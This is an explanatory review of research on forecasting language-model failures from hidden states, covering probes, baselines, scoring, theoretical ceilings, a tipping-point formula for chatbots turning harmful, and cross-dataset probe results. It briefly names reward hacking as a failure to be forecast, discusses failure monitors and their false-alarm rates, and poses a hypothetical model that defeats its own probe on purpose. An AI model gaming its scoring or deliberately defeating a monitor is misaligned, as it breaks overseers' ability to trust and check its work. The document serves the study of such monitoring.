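# Can a Model's Internal States Predict Its Failures Before They Show in Its Output?

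## What is predicted, from what, and how a forecast is scored

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its wrong output tends to be as fluent as its correct output, so a user who doesn't already know the answer gets little warning. For several years, researchers have looked for a warning in the numbers the model computes internally before it produces each word. They try to forecast failures such as wrong answers to trivia questions, code that fails its tests, invented facts ("hallucinations") and misconduct such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Some studies forecast a whole model's performance rather than the outcome of a single answer.

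An early enough warning would let a system stop, look something up, or hand the question to a person. But something much easier to measure, like the length of the question, might give the same warning, and a predictor that works on one set of questions may be useless on another. A good score on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal states are useful for predicting its failures.

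### Hidden states and probes

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adjusts it using the vectors of the tokens to its left. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

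*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) records 2,048 numbers at each of 29 depths for every question, all at the last token of the prompt. This position is popular. Information flows only from left to right, so everything the model has computed about the question can reach the last token before the model generates any of the answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to recover some property. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network: they have adjustable numbers of their own, but they never alter the model. For a yes/no property the formula is

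$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a single number, and $p$ is the estimated probability of an outcome such as a correct answer. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. Then $h = (1, 0.5)$ gives a sum of 1.5 and $p \approx 0.82$, while $h = (-1, 0.5)$ gives a sum of −2.5 and $p \approx 0.08$.

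To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves a hidden state for each, grades the answers as successes (1) or failures (0), and uses an optimiser to find the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the *cross-entropy*. This is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake raises it sharply. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training set by luck. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore adds a penalty on large weights, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* first compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, don't use an optimiser. They average the hidden states for the questions the model got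 right, subtract the average for those it got wrong, and use the difference as $w$.

Studies grade answers differently. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues grade one answer per question, generated without randomness, and count "I don't know" as wrong. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) excludes refusals. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) samples 30 answers per question and trains on the share that are correct. A length limit can matter more than these choices. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a parser could read were correct. A probe trained on the shorter runs would largely have forecast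 whether the model would reach the token limit before finishing its answer.

The probe also has to be tested on questions for which it saw no answers in training. If a researcher samples four answers to each question and splits the *answers* at random into training and test sets, other answers to the test questions end up in the training set, and the probe can score well by learning which questions are hard. Kirin reports that this kind of leak inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model and in earlier versions of Kirin's own study. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids it by splitting the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe fitted on the other four. Choosing the best layer is also a kind of fitting, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions for that choice alone.

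A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the property from the hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that this doesn't establish whether the model itself uses the direction defined by those weights. The probe also doesn't show that the hidden state contains anything missing from the input. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a later layer cannot hold more information about the label than the input did. The layers can, however, rearrange that information into a form that a very simple classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same image as a dump of raw computer code. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person standing near the lion could not use it to recognize the danger.

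### Directions, angles, drift and dimension

The weights $w$ define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many studies work directly with that geometry. Two dimensions are enough to show each quantity they use.

*Projection* measures how far a hidden state lies along a direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use it as their forecast, after subtracting the midpoint $\mu$ between the two averages:

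$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose the states for right answers average $(4, 2)$ and those for wrong answers average $(2, 2)$. Then $w = (2, 0)$ and $\mu = (3, 2)$, and a new state at $(5, 7)$ scores 2. The 7 has no effect because the second component of $w$ is 0.

The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ it is about 0.71. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.2 can be far more alignment than chance would give, even though the directions are almost perpendicular.

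*Principal angles* extend the idea from single directions to subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional relatives). The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Two lines have only one principal angle, which is 45 degrees for the lines spanned by $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. A floor and a wall have two, 0 degrees (along the edge they share) and 90 degrees. A subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, so $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ span the same line and the principal angle is 0, even though the cosine between the two directions is −1.

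*Drift* is the distance between a hidden state and some reference state, such as the state at the start of a conversation or the state that an earlier version of the model computes for the same text. From a reference of $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$ the distance is 5. Some researchers measure the change of angle instead, and in this example it is tiny, with a cosine of 0.994, because the vector grew a lot and barely turned. "The state drifted" can therefore be true on one measure and nearly false on the other. (A detection method with the name DRIFT, from Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, compares different layers within a single pass through the model, which is another thing again.)

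*Effective dimension* describes a whole cloud of hidden states: how many directions does the cloud really spread into? The usual formula is the participation ratio,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the cloud along its principal axes. A round cloud in the plane, with variances 1 and 1, has $D = 4/2 = 2$. A cigar with variances 9 and 1 has $D = 100/82 \approx 1.2$, and a cloud that has collapsed onto a line has $D = 1$. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, describe this ratio as "task-agnostic" because it takes no account of how well the classes separate. They also use a measure of their own, which they too call effective dimension, that gives extra weight to the points that matter most for separating classes. The two can give different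 numbers for the same cloud.

### What "before" means

Researchers use "before" in three quite different senses, and a claim that holds in one of them may have no bearing on the others.

For a single answer, the strictest sense of "before" is before the first answer token, when the predictor can use the hidden state at the end of the prompt but nothing later. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at that position forecasts whether the model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its unit tests. Its AUROC on held-out tasks is 0.881. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone gives 0.657.

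When a model reasons at length or acts in a series of steps, a warning can come at many later points. These warnings come *during reasoning or action*, after the model has produced some text but before it fails.

*Before a model meets new data* concerns forecasts about a model as a whole. Chou and colleagues measure the geometry of an image classifier's hidden states on familiar kinds of images and use it to forecast how well the same features will work on classes it was not trained on. They borrow the medical distinction between diagnosis, which identifies a present condition, and prognosis, which concerns future risk. A prognosis for a model does not predict which particular answers will be wrong.

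A *forecast* in any of these senses differs from *detection*, which identifies a failure that is under way or already in the output. Orgad and colleagues tested probes for both, using the model Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A probe at the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe at the answer itself (the token "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) reached 0.85. Both probes use hidden states and predict the same label, but only the first makes a forecast.

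A test meant to use only text from before the answer can easily include the answer by accident. Kirin's earlier test cut each response just before its final-answer line and treated everything before the cut as pre-answer. When Kirin audited 1,557 responses to logic questions, 56% had stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning before the cut. The revised test uses only the first 48 tokens and drops any response that has stated an answer by then.

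Forecasts from the question alone also have limited accuracy when a model samples its answers with some randomness. The model may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next, but its hidden state at the end of the question is identical both times, so no probe there can tell the two tries apart. The *within-question test* checks whether probes at later tokens can, by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question so that the question's difficulty cannot explain the result.

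### Predictors that do without hidden states

An internal predictor needs access to the model's hidden states, and usually labelled data too, so the fair comparison is with predictions that can be made without that access.

*Token probability* is the obvious starting point because the model already computes it. The measure can be the average or minimum log-probability over the answer's tokens or, for a choice between YES and NO, the gap between their two output scores (the *logit margin*). It is a noisy guide to truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) explain in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are, and that when a true statement can be worded in many ways, its probability is divided among them.

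Researchers obtain a model's *stated confidence* by asking the model itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues prompt each model for a figure from 0 to 100% before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues show a model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the "True" option rather than a written number. This probability, called P(True), can only be measured after the model has proposed an answer.

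*Agreement across samples* is how often a model's answers match when it is asked the same question several times. If nine out of ten answers match, the model is at least consistent. The drawback is that ten samples require ten runs.

*Semantic entropy* refines agreement by grouping the samples by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. With $p_c$ as the share of samples in group $c$, it is

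$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Seven samples for Canberra and three for Sydney give an entropy of $H \approx 0.61$. Ten samples for either city give 0, so no method based on agreement alone can detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu include a method that trains a probe to predict this entropy from hidden states, which would avoid repeated runs at test time.

A *text classifier* learns from past results which questions a given model tends to fail, without using the model's computation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues build one by turning each question into 3,072 numbers with a separate commercial embedding model and fitting a logistic regression to them. A *surface baseline* is simpler still and uses length, format or wording. A probe's predictions can also depend on these features, because hidden states encode prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly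 Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* controls for prompt length by subtracting the part of each hidden-state dimension that it linearly predicts, then running the probe on what remains.

A text classifier is the most important baseline for a forecast made from the question. For a fixed model, the question's text determines the hidden state at the end of the question, so a good enough predictor that sees only the text could in principle make the same forecast. In controlled comparisons, text predictors often do match probes. Researchers use the term *privileged information* for information about a model's success that its own hidden states provide and an outside observer's do not. Token probabilities for a full answer and agreement across samples are less direct baselines at this stage, since both require the model to write something first.

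### Scoring the forecast

AUROC, the most common score, is the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher risk score. Suppose two failures receive risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Hussain and Kantarcioglu choose it as their main measure because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common failures are, which lets them compare datasets with different failure rates.

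That independence is a problem for anyone who has to act on the warnings, because *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, depends heavily on the base rate. For example, 20 of 1,000 answers might be failures, and a predictor might catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
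| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The predictor raises 65 alarms, of which 16 are real, for a precision of about 25%. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were failures instead, the same predictor would raise 200 alarms, of which 160 would be real, for a precision of 80%. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, roughly 0.88 if it outputs only "flag" or "don't flag".

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Picking 65 answers at random would find one or two failures, and the predictor finds about twelve times as many. That may be excellent if an alarm only triggers a second check by a program that uses little compute. If each alarm halts a task and summons an engineer, people will probably switch off the monitor because three out of four alarms are false.

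A predictor has good *calibration* if its probabilities match how often failures occur, so that about 30% of the answers it gives a 30% risk do fail. Kadavath and colleagues measure this by sorting forecasts into ten equally filled bins and averaging the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. They also report the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, which reflects both ranking and calibration. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A predictor can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. When they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to forecast its own success on trivia questions and then applied it to arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.928 but the Brier score was 0.194. After they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042. The model trained only on trivia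 had therefore ranked the arithmetic questions in nearly the right order but given them badly wrong probabilities.

Many probes are not meant to be calibrated. The projection score of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, is not a probability. A probe trained on equal numbers of both outcomes, like the one in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gives values of $p$ that suit data where each outcome happens half the time, and anyone using it on data with different rates has to correct for that.

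*Lead time* is the number of tokens or steps between a warning and the failure. If an alarm goes off at token 48 and the model commits to its wrong answer at token 200, the lead time is 152 tokens. Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every run at the first token has the longest possible lead time. Checking a run repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, 20 independent checks would flag 64% of successful runs. The real figure should be lower because successive hidden states in a run are strongly correlated, but a false-alarm rate measured on single answers still does not carry over to a long task.

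### Early history

The models in these early studies are now several generations old. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. P(IK) is therefore a forecast, but it is not a probe on unchanged hidden states, because they adjusted the entire model to produce it. A year later Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, on the hidden states of two unmodified models with about 7 billion parameters. It labelled statements as true or false with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, on topics kept out of training. This is detection rather than forecasting, because the statements were already complete. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They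 found that the signal is strongest at the exact answer tokens, and that a probe trained on one task worked only on other tasks that call for similar skills. On the rest, it did no better than scores from the model's output probabilities, and they urged caution about using such detectors in practice.

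## What theory says about early warning from hidden states

The way a language model works sets some limits on how well any probe can forecast its failures. Interpreting a benchmark score requires knowing these limits, because an AUROC of 0.8 can be mediocre on one task and nearly the best possible on another.

### From hidden state to answer

The loss of information is easiest to follow when the whole answer is one word. Suppose a model reads some premises and a candidate conclusion and has to say whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trace the verdict from the final hidden state $h_L$ to the answer $A$. The model has a list of output weights for each token in its vocabulary, and $u$ is the list for YES minus the list for NO. If the model may choose only between those two tokens, then

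$$m = u \cdot h_L, \qquad A = \text{YES if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise NO}$$

The model reduces the thousands of numbers in the hidden state $h_L$ to one number, the logit margin $m$. That number then determines which of two words the model gives as its answer, $A$. The first proposition is that the best achievable prediction of whether the conclusion is valid cannot improve at either step.

The model answers well only if the hidden states for valid and invalid conclusions separate along $u$ specifically and zero falls between the two groups of margins. Either condition can fail even when the hidden state encodes whether the conclusion is valid.

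The second proposition concerns a model whose answers are uninformative, such as one that always says YES. Such a model is wrong on exactly the invalid conclusions, so anything that predicts validity also predicts failure. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations by comparing how well the margin and a probe rank valid conclusions above invalid ones. The table gives a toy example with two-number hidden states and $u = (1, 0)$, which makes the margin the first number. All the margins are positive, so the model always says YES.

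| Regime | States for valid conclusions | States for invalid conclusions | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated threshold | (6, 0), (7, 0) | (3, 0), (4, 0) | 1 | 1 | Move the threshold from 0 to 5 |
| Concealed verdict | (5, 1), (6, 1) | (5, −1), (6, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | Read or change the hidden state |
| Nothing computed | (5, 0), (6, 0) | (5, 0), (6, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | None from these states |

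If the threshold is miscalibrated, anyone who can see the model's output scores can correct the answers by subtracting one constant. Putting worked examples in the prompt may also help, because it shifts all the margins. If the verdict is concealed, neither remedy works, and getting access to the model's internal states is worth the effort. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, the miscalibrated threshold explained most of the problem and concealment explained only a little.

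"Nothing computed" is a stronger label than the test can justify, and "undetected", the term in the paper's abstract, seems more accurate. A probe score of 0.5 shows that the verdict cannot be read out linearly, but it could still be encoded nonlinearly. The model might also still reach the right verdict if it reasons at length before answering, because that adds computation that the original hidden states did not contain. The scheme also leaves out a case that Villuri and colleagues observed. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margins of some larger models ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the sign of the margin would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

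For one-word answers, then, the margin is a serious alternative to a probe, because it is available at the same moment and needs no training. A probe can even predict less accurately than the margin, because it has to learn its weights from limited data and the proposition applies only to the best possible predictor.

Probes have more potential to improve on the output scores when answers are longer, because the proposition's one-number bottleneck is specific to the one-word task. When a model writes a program, its scores for the first token are a poor summary of whether the program will work, and later tokens also draw on the prompt's hidden states directly, at every layer.

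### What the prompt already fixes

The prompt and the weights determine the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so an observer with both and enough computing power could work out anything that state contains about the coming answer. The same is true partway through the answer, if the observer also has the text written so far.

This sounds like a proof that probes are pointless, and it would be if computation were free. What a probe offers is information in a form that is cheap to read. Villuri and colleagues express this as *usable information*, a concept they take from Xu and colleagues (2020). First choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that an input $X$ carries about an outcome $Y$ is the drop in cross-entropy when the best predictor in the family gets to see $X$:

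$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(Y)] \;-\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(Y \mid X)]$$

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the model will answer correctly exactly when the signs match. The state fully determines the outcome, but a linear probe can't beat guessing, because neither number alone predicts the outcome and no weighted sum of the two separates matches from mismatches. If the next layer appends the product of the two numbers, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a linear probe can predict the outcome perfectly. The new layer adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it raises the information a linear probe can use from 0 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no outcome.

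The definition also shows why comparisons between probes and text classifiers are hard to interpret. Each method pairs an input with a family of predictors. A bigger text model, or the same one with more past results to learn from, can extract more from the same question, so a probe's advantage over a small text classifier may shrink against a larger one. The probe will still need less compute, because the model has already processed the question and the probe adds only one weighted sum.

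### The ceiling that sampling sets

When a model samples its answers, a forecast based on the prompt and weights can at best identify the model's success rate on each question, and those rates determine the forecast's maximum accuracy.

Suppose a model samples one answer to each of 1,000 questions, succeeding 90% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the other half. The easy half yields about 450 successes and 50 failures, and the hard half 150 successes and 350 failures. A perfect forecaster knows both rates and gives every hard question the higher risk. If one failure and one success are drawn at random, the failure is from the hard half with probability 350/400 and the success is from the easy half with probability 450/600, so the forecaster ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.875 × 0.75 ≈ 0.656. In another 31.25% of pairs, both answers come from the same half, and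 these ties count as half right. The total is 0.656 + 0.156 ≈ 0.81.

No probe at the end of the prompt can be expected to beat that figure on these questions. In general, if $p$ and $p'$ are the success rates of two questions drawn at random and $\bar{p}$ is the average rate, the ceiling is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p - p'|}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1 - \bar{p})}$$

The ceiling depends on how widely the rates differ. With rates of 70% and 50% instead of 90% and 30%, the average is still 60%, but the ceiling falls to about 0.60. If the model answers without randomness, every rate is 0% or 100% and the ceiling is 1.

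This makes scores from different studies hard to compare. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use answers generated without randomness, so none of the shortfall in their results comes from sampling. On the sampled questions in the example, by contrast, an AUROC of 0.78 would be almost the highest possible. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by sampling each question many times, as Kadavath and colleagues did, and putting the observed rates into the formula. With only a few samples per question, the estimate is too high because chance makes the observed rates more spread out than the true ones.

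The ceiling rises as the model writes, because each sampled token settles some of the uncertainty. Suppose that on the hard questions the model takes a good opening step a third of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time, but succeeds only 5% of the time after a bad one. Its overall success rate on these questions is still 30%. A forecaster who waits for the opening step has a ceiling of about 0.90 instead of 0.81, but gives less warning. The opening step is also in the text by then, so the ceiling rises for text-only predictors too.

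### What makes a geometric claim testable

Anyone who tries enough measures of hidden states, such as angles, distances and dimensions, on a known set of failures will probably find one that correlates with them. The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for a higher standard, under which a claim about a model's internals can help evaluate the model only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is *falsifiable* if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. A method is *reproducible* if it finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and on somewhat different data. A claim is *predictive* if it specifies what will happen under conditions nobody has tried yet.

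Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a masculine or feminine word for "doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a researcher who finds a neuron that drives the masculine choice can't tell from that data whether it responds to doctors or to men. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but may be fine if it responds to men. Only sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors can settle the question. A probe for correct answers has the same problem if the hard questions in its training set are also the long ones.

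Researchers who make claims about geometry must also specify which quantity they would measure. Lee and colleagues list angles between subspaces, intrinsic dimension and distances between concept subspaces as candidates, each of which implies a different prediction about failure on unfamiliar data. They don't pick one, but they insist that the quantity must distinguish between explanations. Suppose a model does badly on questions in a new format, and its hidden states on those questions have both moved and flattened into fewer directions. A researcher who blames the movement should predict failure on another format that moves the states without flattening them. Until someone runs that test, the original failure supports movement and flattening equally as explanations.

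In their summary table, Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and none passes on all three. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe" predictive. The other families are sparse autoencoders (which break hidden states down into many candidate concepts), concept bottleneck models (which route a decision through concepts that experts have labelled) and attention maps (which fail on all three). Lee and colleagues give no separate argument for the probing ratings. The pass on reproducibility looks generous, because their definition requires an interpretation to hold on data unlike the training data, and the probes of Orgad and colleagues mostly did not transfer between tasks that call for different skills.

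### Can a probe define truth?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, makes a broader argument by adapting a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Jansma considers a probe that labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE, and gives it this one: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. English can describe any probe that a researcher can define, so every such probe mislabels sentences like this.

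Jansma also tested this in a toy demonstration on the model Qwen3.5-4B. A probe trained on 120 labelled sentences classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, but its scores on the self-undermining sentences varied widely. Self-reference alone wasn't the cause, since the probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English".

One possible reply is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", can then have a consistent score of 0.5, which solves $x = 1 - x$. Jansma answers with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". Any score below 0.5 makes that sentence entirely true, and any other score makes it entirely false, so no consistent score exists.

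The argument is sound, but it only rules out a probe that is right about *every* sentence, and forecasting failures doesn't require one. AUROC is an average over a set of cases, so if one test item in 10,000 is a trick sentence, the guaranteed error barely changes the score. The outcome to be forecast is also usually much narrower than truth. For example, it may be whether a program passes its unit tests, which has an answer whatever the program's text refers to.

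A closer parallel for forecasting would be a system that shows the model its own probe score and tells it to succeed if the probe predicts failure and fail if the probe predicts success. If the model complied, no probe could forecast its results correctly. Systems in ordinary use don't give the model its probe score.

### The tipping-point formula

A theory can also try to predict when a failure will occur. In October 2026, the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University published a formula for this in the journal *Patterns*. It predicts when a chatbot will switch from helpful to potentially harmful responses, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported that the formula was correct in 18 of 19 cases, on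 seven public models from three developers. Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports the same count and describes the method.

They begin with six phrases typical of a desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and six typical of an undesirable one, such as "The Earth is flat". They run the phrases through the model and average the hidden states at the second-to-last layer, which gives a vector $B$ for the desirable set and $D$ for the undesirable set. A third vector, $C$, is the average over the conversation so far. The forecast depends first on the sign of

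$$x = C \cdot (D - B)$$

If $x$ is positive, the model should produce undesirable content immediately. This method is similar to the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which also uses the difference between two averages, but here the researchers write the example phrases themselves instead of grading the model's answers.

If $x$ is negative, the formula gives the number of desirable phrases, $n^*$, that the model will write before it tips. The derivation relies on a drastically simplified transformer. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), a related paper by the same physicists, lists the simplifications: one effective attention head per layer (attention is the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones), the identity in place of the learned matrices, and no information about word order. After $n$ desirable phrases, the model's state is then a weighted average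 in which the conversation has weight $e^{B \cdot C}$ and each phrase has weight $e^{B \cdot B}$. The output tips when this average overlaps equally with $D$ and $B$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n^* = \frac{C \cdot (D - B)}{B \cdot (B - D)} \, e^{B \cdot (C - B)}$$

For example, let $B = (1, 0)$, $D = (1.5, 1)$ and $C = (1, -3)$. Then $x = -2.5$, so the model starts out well. But $B \cdot D = 1.5$ is larger than $B \cdot B = 1$, so each desirable phrase pushes the state 0.5 towards the undesirable side. The exponential factor is 1 here, so five phrases cancel the initial −2.5 and $n^* = 5$. If $B \cdot D$ were smaller than $B \cdot B$, a conversation that started out well would never tip.

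This is a good kind of claim by the standard of Lee and colleagues, because it rests on one quantity whose sign can turn out wrong. The tests are much more limited than the headlines suggest. Johnson and Huo used three loaded prompts ("Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?") on seven older models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, none of them trained as a chat assistant. The formula was right for 19 of the 21 combinations of prompt and model. The press figure of 18 out of 19 leaves out two cases close to the boundary.

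Those scores are for a two-way choice between tipping immediately and tipping later, so they don't measure whether the output tipped after five phrases when five were forecast. Johnson and Huo compare the result with a 50% guessing rate, but always naming the more common outcome would do better than that unless the two were equally common. For the six smaller models, they also judged the generated sentences by meaning, which agreed with the single-token result in 16 of 18 cases. They compute the forecast after the model has written one token, so it isn't quite a forecast from the prompt alone. The method also works poorly with negation, because "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share most of their words and have similar hidden states.

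Johnson and Huo checked whether the simplifications matter. They ran a complete transformer block with 50 sets of random weights, and it tipped after about 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for the formula alone. However, they built its attention matrices by adding a little noise to simple selector and identity matrices. The test therefore shows that the result holds under small departures from the simplified model, but the matrices that a real model learns could differ from it much more.

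*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the first version of their paper, gives a formula for the tipping point and claims that it is "hard-wired" from the moment a response begins. When a model answers without randomness, this is true of every word in the response, because the prompt and the weights determine all of it. If the model samples, the ceiling from the previous example also applies to tipping points.

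The evidence for commercial chatbots is indirect because Johnson and Huo had no access to the models' hidden states. They matched features of the formula to patterns in published safety tests. For eight prompts from a study of ChatGPT, they computed $x$ on the open model Pythia-12B instead. Europa Press also describes an experiment in which the same questions produced undesirable answers in one order and acceptable answers in another. The formula predicts this effect, but so does almost any theory in which earlier text influences later text.

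Their largest test covers 207,443 chatbot turns from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor of whether the chatbot's next turn would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7, while the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. The regression uses labels on the messages and no hidden states, so anyone who has the transcript and can label it can make the same forecast.

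## Predicting errors from the question alone

The strictest forecasts use only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model generates any output. A text classifier could in principle match these forecasts, so the gap between a probe's score and a good text classifier's score matters more than the probe's score alone.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the widest test. They had six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer questions from TriviaQA, then computed the difference-of-averages direction between right and wrong answers for each model. They repeated this at every second layer (every fourth in the two largest models) and kept the layer that ranked held-out trivia questions best. Early layers did poorly. The best layer was usually near or past the middle, though in Llama 3.3 70B it was layer 76 of 80. Only 160 graded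 questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of 48,540.

They then applied each model's trivia direction, unchanged, to five other sets of questions. Three test narrow factual knowledge: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two are simple sums ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models. The text classifier is a logistic regression on question embeddings, also trained only on trivia.

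| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beats the direction for five of the six models, all except Llama 3.3 70B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also fitted an ensemble of decision trees to the same embeddings. It scores 0.83 to 0.90 and beats the direction on all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. In these tests, anyone with thousands of graded answers to the kind of question they expect would have predicted errors better with the ensemble than with the direction.

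On new subjects the order mostly reverses, and the direction beats both baselines for all six models on people and cities. On medals its lead is small, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the text classifier is ahead (0.622 against 0.586), although the paper's prose calls the direction the strongest method there.

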